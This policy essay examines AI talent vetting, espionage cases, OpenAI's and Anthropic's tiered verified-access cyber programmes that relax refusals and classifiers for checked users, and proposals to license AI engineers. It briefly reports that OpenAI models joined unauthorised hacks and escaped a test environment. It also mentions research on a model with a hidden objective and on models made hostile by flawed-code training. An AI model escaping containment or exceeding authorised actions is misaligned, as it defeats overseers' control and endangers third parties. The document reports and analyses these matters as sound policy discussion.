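Excluding foreign staff would badly hurt American companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure overstates the share the June order could have covered, since many of these researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, and some are Americans who studied abroad. But most of those who became citizens first came on a visa, and the effects of deterring the next group from coming would appear only years later.

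Newer figures show the same pattern. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, according to Just Security. Just Security also reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That figure must describe a narrower group, because so many China-educated researchers work for Chinese universities and companies. In a count that is easier to interpret, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2019 were still there in 2025.

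Theft is also a danger. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year he had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI computers to a personal account, partly by pasting their contents into a notes program and saving them as PDFs. During the same period he took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and began founding another. A check when Google hired him in 2019 would have found neither role. Continuing vetting might have found them, and monitoring software might have detected the copying.

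The case against the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan is much less settled. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, security footage had placed Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, near the room about half a dozen times, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI fired him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial starts on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

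Prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings from OpenAI that September, many of them of conversations about possible trade secrets. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* also reports their claim that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

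Even if a jury accepts all the prosecutors' allegations, a ban on foreigners using advanced models would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room. The staff's search of the room and the camera the company then installed there did more. A review of foreign contacts might have raised questions earlier. CNBC described Alfozan as a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, and if he held that position while at OpenAI, such a review would ask about it. But many engineers have investments and friends abroad, and very few of them secretly record meetings.

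### Travel limits in China and visa screening in Australia

The Chinese government also worries about losing these people. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they would give away secrets or that American police would detain them. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

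China has published no general rule on restricting researchers' travel, so outsiders can't tell how many people are affected or how they might get permission to go. The limits may stop some researchers from taking what they know to a foreign employer. They also keep researchers away from conferences where they would learn from others, and could persuade ambitious students already abroad to stay there. Chinese scientists may now have to explain trips between China and the United States, whichever country they work in.

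Australia screens foreign researchers under published rules. Since April 2024 it has been able to refuse many kinds of visa to applicants who pose an unreasonable risk of an unwanted transfer of "critical technology", a list that includes machine learning. A foreign research student who later wants to switch to a listed subject may need approval first. A separate law that took effect in September 2024 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply listed military or dual-use technology to some foreign people inside Australia without a permit. The law exempts citizens and permanent residents of the United States, Britain and about 25 other countries, and doesn't apply to fundamental research.

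Unlike Anthropic's foreign staff on the morning of 12 June, an applicant in Australia can at least find out in advance which subjects will attract attention. Officials also assess her individually before she moves her family and starts work. But the term "unreasonable risk" leaves them a lot of discretion, and a doctoral student can rarely say exactly what her research will produce in three years.

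## Verified access to AI models for security and biology researchers

The June 2026 order was unusual because a government decided who could use an American AI model. Normally the company that runs the model decides. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to relax restrictions for some outside researchers through verified access, in which a company gives more capable or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

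The companies check the person because a request often doesn't reveal what the answer is for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might be a programmer who wants to repair her own program, but could also be a thief who has pasted in a hospital's software. Refusing every such request would deny the programmer a useful tool, while answering every one would help the thief. Google could disregard who sent a bug report once the report included code that proved the flaw, but an AI company can't judge a request by its result, because by then the user already has the answer.

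### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026. It had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its newest model at the time, to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used separate programs called classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. Either safeguard could also interrupt legitimate security work. Under the programme, users who verified their identity would face fewer interruptions, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

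Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, described the individual check as a photo of a government identity document, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Businesses applied for a whole team through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. An identity document mainly helps OpenAI trace someone after misuse, which may be enough to deter a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, but it doesn't show that its holder is a skilled or honest security researcher.

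In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, in an announcement with the same title as Willison's post (2026). It also added higher tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused less security work and could examine a finished program for flaws without its source code. OpenAI began with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. It wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time, so that it would not arbitrarily decide who could defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

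GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code to exploit the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

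The request did not show that the user had permission to attack that website. OpenAI relied on its earlier check of the user, on monitoring, and on the user's promise to test systems only with their owners' permission. For users with ordinary trusted access, it still blocked requests for help with stealing credentials, spreading malware or breaking into other people's systems.

### What each tier unlocks

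In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue turned off the classifiers that screened security requests to OpenAI's main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them without trusted access and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3 per cent.

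These figures come from OpenAI's own test, and Blue is meant for less aggressive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Still, the figures show that a Blue user who needs to write a complicated exploit gains almost nothing from approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from several companies' models.

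OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and, according to SiliconANGLE, gave it first to a limited number of Daybreak customers. Under OpenAI's late-November rules, Blue approval normally does not change Astra's safeguards. A user gets fewer refusals only inside an organisation with Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. That number covers the whole programme, and presumably far fewer people can use GPT-6 Cyber.

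A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved users may not share or resell their access or build it into a product for customers. In August OpenAI announced that, from September, individuals would need hardware security keys, which make it harder to take over an account with a stolen password. For GPT-6 Cyber it added monitoring and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI during high-risk work.

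### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began more cautiously. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations that secure critical software, about 40 of them according to Axios's April report. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

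In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 without letting more people instruct it directly. Business customers could have the model scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Security companies could build it into products that return only a specific result, such as a patch. Because these customers can't type instructions to Mythos, they can't ask it to write an attack. However, an attacker could submit someone else's code and use the list of flaws, so this approach still depends on some check of what customers scan.

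Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the blocking of security work on its less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. In October it divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Glasswing members would move to the highest tier, Specialized Access. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI offered these tiers:

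| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
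| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly reversed positions on access for individuals since April. Anthropic now lets approved individuals use its Mythos models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, but OpenAI doesn't offer individuals the same access to Astra.

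For Red Team Access, Anthropic relies heavily on credentials that others award. A testing company can submit a recent credit for finding a CVE-listed flaw, or an accreditation such as Britain's CHECK. An organisation's own attack team can submit its members' OSCP certificates. Anthropic doesn't have to set its own exam, but its screening shares the weaknesses of these credentials. Organisations must also attest that they run background checks, so Anthropic depends on employers to vet their staff, much as the American government does for the most dangerous pathogens.

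Anthropic may refuse an organisation for reasons that have little to do with skill. It considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could include Trenchant, the company Peter Williams stole from. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government.

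Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. This is a drawback for researchers because the stored data may describe unrepaired flaws. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

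### An independent researcher applies

A researcher who has no employer and lives on bug bounties can apply to OpenAI for Blue if she is at least 18. She must prove her identity, and OpenAI may ask about her work. It also considers the risk and her ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known researcher could show more easily than a beginner. If OpenAI approves her, she gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some other models. She can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals have it as an exception.

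To get verified access from Anthropic, an independent security researcher needs a paid plan and a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. The researcher must also describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Approval covers independent bug bounty research that follows each bounty's rules. Work for a client needs separate approval.

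Defense Access lets her confirm that a flaw is real. To write exploits, she would need Red Team Access, which Anthropic doesn't give to individuals, regardless of skill. She could set up a company, but one route for small testing firms requires at least two testers with certificates. A recent CVE credit would meet the evidence requirement for a testing firm of any size, but it has to be in the company's name, so the flaws she found earlier under her own name may not count. She would also have to meet the security requirements for organisations, and approval still isn't guaranteed.

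If Anthropic refuses a researcher, she can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Its published rules don't let her appeal to anyone outside the company. Once approved, she can contest a blocked request through a form that Anthropic (2026) described in an email to a user. Anthropic's staff then review the block.

OpenAI may be stricter about failed identity checks. In a thread on its forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, one user wrote that support staff had repeatedly told him that they couldn't override or explain the result and that he couldn't retry or appeal. He asked only for someone to confirm that OpenAI had recorded Persona's answer correctly. In another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user named Alenezi described himself as a certified bug bounty hunter whose document check kept failing.

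Some users reported losing access. One wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that his approval disappeared after a day without explanation. Another wrote in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that he lost access when his paid plan lapsed and then couldn't regain it.

These are unverified complaints from people with a reason to post, so they can't show how often OpenAI refuses someone wrongly. Some of these people may have been refused for good reasons that they don't know or didn't mention. But a researcher who can't learn why she was refused can't correct a mistake. American biologists whom the FBI disqualifies from handling dangerous pathogens can at least appeal.

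### Access for life scientists

Biological questions can be as ambiguous as security ones, but approval for security work doesn't help a biologist. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of its cyber programme.

OpenAI announced a separate Life Science Research Special Access Program in its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5. OpenAI would vet customers in fields such as biodefence by reviewing their biosafety and security controls and what they planned to do. Those it approved would get a less restricted version of the model that gave detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block the answers most directly useful for making a weapon. Anthropic had also allowed for exemptions for vetted users in May 2025, when it began using classifiers to block dangerous biology questions.

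A review of biosafety controls favours people who belong to a laboratory. This is more reasonable in biology than in computer security, since few biologists can do experiments at home, but it disadvantages researchers who work only with genetic data and a computer. FBI approval to handle select agents would be a convenient credential for an AI company to accept, but it only covers people at registered institutions and doesn't show whether a particular question has a good purpose.

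Permission is harder to define in biology than in security. A bank can agree to a test of its own network, but a biologist can't get consent from everyone an escaped virus might infect. Withdrawing access also achieves less in biology. A company can stop a hacker from using its model for the next attack, but a biologist who has already learned a dangerous method will remember it.

### The arguments about private checks

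Someone whom OpenAI refuses verified access can still look for flaws with other tools without risking a fine, so verified access is not a licence in the legal sense. That makes a private check easier to defend than a ban, and quicker to introduce. Singapore's licensing rules for security testers came into force about four years after the law passed, while OpenAI changed its tiers in April, May and August 2026. Automated identity checks can also handle thousands of applicants, which an examining board would struggle to do.

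Defenders also seem to benefit. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't solved in weeks of occasional effort, but he is a customer quoted in the seller's publicity. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. It presented this as a preview of the model's abilities, so the result is weak evidence of what approved outsiders have achieved.

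Critics object to how much the companies decide alone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published after the June order by RUSI, a British defence research institute, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic has since published a detailed list of the evidence it wants from applicants, which answers part of this. It has done less about recourse, because it also decides whether to reconsider the applicants it refuses.

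Competition between companies gives researchers some protection against being wrongly refused. A user in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* wrote that he had failed OpenAI's check but immediately passed "CVP", apparently Anthropic's programme. But only a few companies make frontier models, and if they all adopt similar rules, a researcher refused by one may be refused by all. Both companies already reserve their highest tiers for organisations, which excludes independent researchers.

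Foreign researchers also have to worry about the US government, which helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier and showed in June that it could cut off foreigners altogether. RUSI warns that such restrictions may push other countries to build their own models or rely on Chinese ones. Anthropic could reply that some governments can force a company to hand over its access, and that an honest employee could do little to stop them. That is a good reason to examine an organisation's circumstances, but a weak reason to exclude everyone in a country.

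People can also misuse approved accounts. Security keys and short-lived passwords for programs make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop a researcher from lending her computer to a friend or using her account to commit a crime. Monitoring may catch some of this misuse, though a permitted penetration test can look much like a criminal attack. Neither company's published access rules include a count of users removed for misuse, so readers can't judge from them how well the monitoring works.

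Checking the user doesn't guarantee that the model will act as intended, either. The Vanguard USA's article notes that OpenAI's 5.6 models took part in unauthorised hacks that summer, including one in which they escaped a test environment. An honest penetration tester could give a model a lawful task and find that it had attacked the wrong company. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set, but it advises Daybreak users to keep their agents away from sensitive systems and review the agents' actions.

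Open-weight models may weaken the case for these checks more than any flaw in the checks does, because an attacker can remove such a model's safeguards without passing an identity check. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who do this. RUSI found that open models had come much closer to the best closed ones on security tests, though the closed ones still had an advantage in the most difficult kinds of attack.

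If attackers can get similar models within a few months, verified access mainly gives defenders a head start. This helps only if defenders get access quickly and can use the models for their work. Wrongly refusing a legitimate researcher could then be a serious mistake, because an attacker may have a similar model by the time she gets approval.

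## Proposals to license individual AI engineers

No outside body examines the people who build AI models, although OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of penetration testers who want a model to write exploits. Some lawyers, computer scientists and professional societies think an outside body should examine the builders too. The most developed proposal comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that AI engineers should need an individual licence, much as doctors do, and should risk losing it for careless work.

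Sharma blames much of the harm AI causes on engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. One of her examples is the hundreds of AI tools developers made to help hospitals with Covid-19. Researchers who reviewed 731 tools for diagnosing patients or predicting the course of the disease found five that performed adequately in reliable studies. Another team examined 62 tools that read chest scans and judged none fit for clinical use. Some developers had built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks.

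A competence test might have prevented many of those mistakes, which were basic enough for a trained statistician to recognise. It would do less to stop someone from using a well-functioning frontier model to attack a hospital's computers.

### What Sharma's licence would require

Sharma wants Congress to set up a federal licensing board, so that the rules are the same in every state. The board would first have to define AI engineering. She thinks the definition must include training a model, but leaves open whether it includes collecting the training data or testing the result. The board could change the definition later and let less qualified people do work that had become routine, as has happened in medicine with nurse practitioners.

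Many leading universities already teach similar AI courses, but Sharma finds that very few require any on safety, security or ethics. She would make such courses compulsory. She is vaguer about the examination. *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an earlier version of her proposal, left the board to decide whether to require an examination, a degree or some years of work experience.

Sharma's model for the standards is the American Psychiatric Association's manual for diagnosing mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, trying out draft criteria in practice and inviting public comment. This is a demanding model for AI, because a board that began such a process in mid-2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, would have finished around the time Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. She answers that experts can revise their own standards faster than a legislature can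 revise a law, and can begin with crude rules against the worst practices.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and hold a hearing if necessary. Penalties would range from a fine or extra training to loss of the licence.

The licence would also expose engineers to the malpractice suits that Knight and Leveson feared. But a jury in a malpractice case, unlike one in an ordinary negligence case, can't decide that the whole industry was careless. It must rely on expert testimony about what the profession accepts, and an engineer may follow a minority view if responsible experts support it. Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

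People outside the contract could also sue, but an engineer's insurance would run out long before it compensated all the victims of a serious attack.

As Mittelstadt noted, investigators can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person. Sharma responds with the example of the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would similarly hold the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the tests.

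That rule settles whom to blame. The Hyatt engineers could have found the weakness by calculating the load on a steel connection, but nobody can yet calculate whether a frontier model will behave safely. An engineer who approves a model can confirm that her colleagues ran the accepted tests, and she couldn't honestly promise much more.

### Can a licence help an engineer refuse an order?

Sharma's most important claim is that licensing would help engineers resist pressure from their employers. Suppose a manager wants to release a model next week and tells an engineer to skip a test that takes a month. Today she can obey, argue or resign, and the company can give the job to someone else. If the profession's standards required the test, she could lose her licence or face a lawsuit for skipping it, and so could anyone who replaced her. The company would also risk having to pay a legal claim.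 Sharma compares this to a hospital, which can't make a doctor see twice as many people if that would compromise patient care.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) had described the same predicament four years earlier. In its example, a developer finds that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting it may make the product perform worse. She tells her managers, who ignore her and threaten to replace her. The example comes from developers who approached the three researchers at conferences, so it is good evidence that this happens, but not of how often it happens. The researchers think a professional code would help because another member of the profession would be very unlikely to do what the first developer had refused to do.

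Sharma's argument depends on the board disciplining engineers effectively. If 99 licensed engineers refuse to approve a model and the hundredth agrees, the company still gets its approval, so the board would have to punish the hundredth severely enough to deter others. Sharma admits that American medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors, and that the public often finds their discipline slow, secretive and lenient. An engineer who expected the same from an AI board would have little reason to fear it, and her manager wouldn't believe her when she said her licence was at risk. Sharma therefore wants the board to have ample funding and open proceedings, and suggests that a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards.

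A code without penalties doesn't seem to help. Hadley cites an experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics did not change how students and professionals answered 11 questions about ethical decisions in software. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies that found codes have no noticeable effect on misconduct unless the organisation enforces them and makes them part of its culture. Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that this is why engineers need a board that can end their careers. But the same review suggests that how employers behave matters a great deal, and Mittelstadt wanted ethical rules for AI businesses as well as their employees.

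Frontier engineers already have bargaining power that the developer in the hiring example lacked. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Sharma took the episode as a sign that voluntary self-governance fails when safety would cause a company to lose its advantage. It also shows that engineers can defeat a company's board without a licence, and that they may side with management. A licence is most useful to an engineer who already wants to refuse to take part in a risky release. One who agrees with her employer, or owns shares in the company, may go along with the release unless she thinks the licensing board will catch her.

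Sharma also hopes that licensed engineers would share safety information with competitors. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain, and American law stops people who patent a surgical procedure from enforcing the patent against other doctors. Surgeons can share new techniques freely because the techniques can't be used as weapons. A report on how users bypassed a model's safeguards would help other companies repair theirs, but it would also help an attacker who obtained it. AI engineers would probably need something closer to the linux-distros list, with rules about who may read a warning and when they must publish it.

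### Research and models that nobody sells

Sharma's licence would cover people who build commercial AI products. She leaves out research laboratories and open-source communities because they don't offer a product to the public. She compares them to medical researchers, who can study a new treatment in a laboratory without practising medicine.

This exemption works for the Covid-19 tools, which harmed patients only when hospitals used them. A frontier model can cause harm before anyone sells it, because employees test and use it inside the company first, and someone could steal its weights before release. In the summer of 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Sharma's proposal doesn't settle whether the engineers who run such a test would need a licence. A board could reasonably treat testing a model meant for sale as part of building a commercial product. It would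 have more trouble extending the rule to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

A company could also exploit the exemption by training its models in a research division and passing them to licensed engineers shortly before release. By then the researchers would have made most of the important choices. Sharma criticises the regulation of finished products for coming too late, but in this case her licence would also come too late.

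Licensing engineers would not fully control the release of open models either. Sharma imagines the profession forbidding its members to open-source highly capable models, so that Meta could not order its engineers to publish one. But a volunteer group such as EleutherAI would need no licence and could ignore the ban.

The comparison with medicine is also incomplete. A doctor who tries a new drug on volunteers needs approval from an ethics committee, and a microbiologist who works with anthrax needs FBI clearance. Medical licensing can leave out laboratory research because other rules control its most serious dangers, but AI research has few such rules.

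Still, the exemption protects valuable work. Researchers at Truthful AI, who had no product to sell, found that training models on flawed code made them hostile. If the researchers had needed a licence to retrain a model, they might have found this later or not at all. A licence for all AI research would also face constitutional objections in the United States.

### Other proposals

Mittelstadt suggested that licensing start with developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that society licenses people who provide a public service but not the people who build machines to replace them. Hadley gives the example of a bus driver, who needs a licence, while the engineer who writes the software for a driverless bus does not. Mittelstadt's main concern was accountability. A medical board can stop a negligent doctor from working, whereas the ACM and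 the IEEE can only expel a member, who can still work in the field.

Requiring licences first for engineers who work on risky uses would keep the number of licences small. But engineers who train a general-purpose model don't know all its future uses. The same model may help both a novelist and a police force, and once it is in use, it is too late to decide whether the engineers who trained it needed a licence.

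In Britain, the campaign comes from BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, which has about 70,000 members. According to Futurescot, an earlier BCS paper recommended that everyone in a high-stakes AI role be a registered professional and that AI professionals have clear routes for whistleblowing. UKAuthority reported that BCS wanted to avoid an AI version of the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office took sub-postmasters to court over losses reported by its faulty accounting system, and some went to prison. BCS can strike members off its register but can't stop them from working. UKAuthority also reported that BCS therefore wanted the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in fields such as AI, with regular renewal.

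The Post Office case only partly supports this. An engineer with a professional duty to the public might have spoken up sooner about the faults. But senior officials knew the system had severe problems, and a licence for engineers would not have covered those officials.

BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) more modestly asks the government to require registration for technology jobs in the public sector, including those of contractors, beginning with senior staff. It pays particular attention to roles involving automated decisions about essential services, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure. BCS calls this registration, but it assesses applicants and could reject them, so the scheme is really a certification that one large employer would require. People who train a model in San Francisco would probably not need it, even if a British contractor used their model to process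 benefit claims.

BCS supports its case with a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults in August 2025. In the poll, 85 per cent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow a code of conduct, and 82 per cent wanted chartered or registered status for people in high-impact AI roles. BCS called the support "irrefutable". However, the first question compared the register to those for doctors and lawyers, and the published results include no question about cost. BCS also runs the register it recommends. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but not that registered engineers build safer systems.

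In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has proposed that people who design, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. Taken literally, this could bring back the general engineering examination, which deterred software engineers from seeking the earlier licence and which the engineers NSPE represents have already passed.

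The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told the BBC that people close to powerful AI systems should have "a kind of certification" and ethical training, and that companies making these systems should register with governments and accept audits (Pringle, 2023, *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*). Two months later, he told a Senate subcommittee that governments could reduce the danger of powerful AI by influencing four things, including access, meaning who can work on it, under what rules and with what oversight (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

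Bengio gave few details, and a certificate alone would not keep anyone out. But his suggestion covers staff who work on a model before its release, which Sharma's may not. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view. He supported regulating products but saw no point in regulating research and development, because he thought doing so would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer.

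| Proposal | Who would have to qualify | What it would require | Would it cover research before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Education, proof of competence and mandatory standards | Unclear for products, and no for research laboratories |
| Mittelstadt | Developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, at first | A licence like those of other high-risk professions | Only if the use is already known |
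| BCS | Technology staff and contractors in the public sector | Assessment, a code of conduct and continuing training | Mostly no |
| NSPE | People whose AI work directly affects public safety | The standards for professional engineers | Possibly |
| Bengio | People close to powerful AI systems | Some kind of certification and ethical training | Yes |

### What would the examiners test?

The law professor Bryan Choi has argued that courts should judge software developers by a professional standard of care. According to Sharma, Choi doubts that this suits AI engineers, because their field is young and experts have not agreed on its standards. Licensing examiners would have the same problem, because they can't test engineers on knowledge that nobody has. Bengio told the Senate that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against escaping human control. In that case, examiners could not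 certify that an engineer knew how to build a demonstrably safe one.

Sharma replies that professions develop standards by organising themselves. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and lawyers and accountants also face situations that no rule covers. A board could still forbid the worst practices. In her 2023 article, she complains that people build models without understanding the statistics they need. She also notes that engineers already know how to check data for bias and red-team a model (deliberately attack it to find its faults).

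A licensing board could test some of the relevant skills with a practical examination, as OffSec does for security testers. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. A board could give candidates a similar model and a few days to examine it. Passing would show real skill, though the examiners could plant only faults they had already thought of.

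The legal standard is a more serious problem in a young field. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they might have avoided with working radios, which few tug owners provided at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A professional standard based on custom would have given the owners a good defence. A licence that brings this standard with it could make AI engineers harder to sue when every company skips a test that it ought to run.

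Choi himself has suggested that, for now, courts should hold AI developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for the harm they cause however careful they had been. Courts would then not have to decide what a competent engineer would have done. But strict liability compensates victims only after they have been harmed, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

### Who counts as an AI engineer?

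Model training involves people who write code, run data centres, choose data and grade the model's answers. Some have backgrounds in physics or linguistics. Hadley observes that data science is not yet clearly defined as a field, which makes even a voluntary certificate hard to design. As with cryptographers and software engineers, a broad licence would burden many harmless people, while a narrow one could miss the person who decides to skip a safety test.

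Sharma wants the board to draw the boundary because the board can move it more easily than Congress can. This gives the board a lot of power over people's jobs, and a researcher might not know from one year to the next whether her work is legal.

The seal offers a better solution. Most engineers on a bridge don't need a licence if a licensed engineer reviews and approves the design. An AI company could likewise name a few people who must approve a large training run, the internal use of a new model, and its release. The board would have to examine perhaps a few dozen people at each company, and it would not have to decide whether the contractor who graded the answers was an engineer. But only those few people would gain the power to refuse. As AI systems do more of the research, the signatories would also have to approve work that no licensed person had done.

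### Newcomers and incumbents

Sharma accepts much of the criticism of licensing boards. Cosmetologists in the United States need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, a difference that is hard to explain by the risks of their work. Doctors on medical boards have kept the number of doctors low and required doctors to be involved in care that doesn't need them.

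She also describes how a profession can weaken its own standards, a risk that worried Friedman and Leland less. As American doctors lost favour with courts and the public, they turned to state legislatures, which capped damages and wrote medical guidelines into statutes that patients could not challenge as inadequate. An AI profession that feared lawsuits might ask for the same protection.

Her remedy is a board with equal numbers of members from inside and outside the occupation, and antitrust action against boards that abuse their power. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that North Carolina's dental board, on which practising dentists held most of the seats, could face an antitrust case for driving out cheaper teeth-whitening providers. But antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies, so the ruling might not help much against the federal board that Sharma wants. Outside members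 are also a limited safeguard in a technical field, because they may have to rely on the engineers to tell them whether a requirement is necessary.

Sharma argues that an individual licence is better for competition than a company licence. An engineer who left a large company to start her own could keep her licence and show it to investors and customers. This would help a start-up that sells AI tools to hospitals. It would help much less if the company wanted to train a frontier model, since its founders would need a great deal of money for chips and would probably have strong reputations already.

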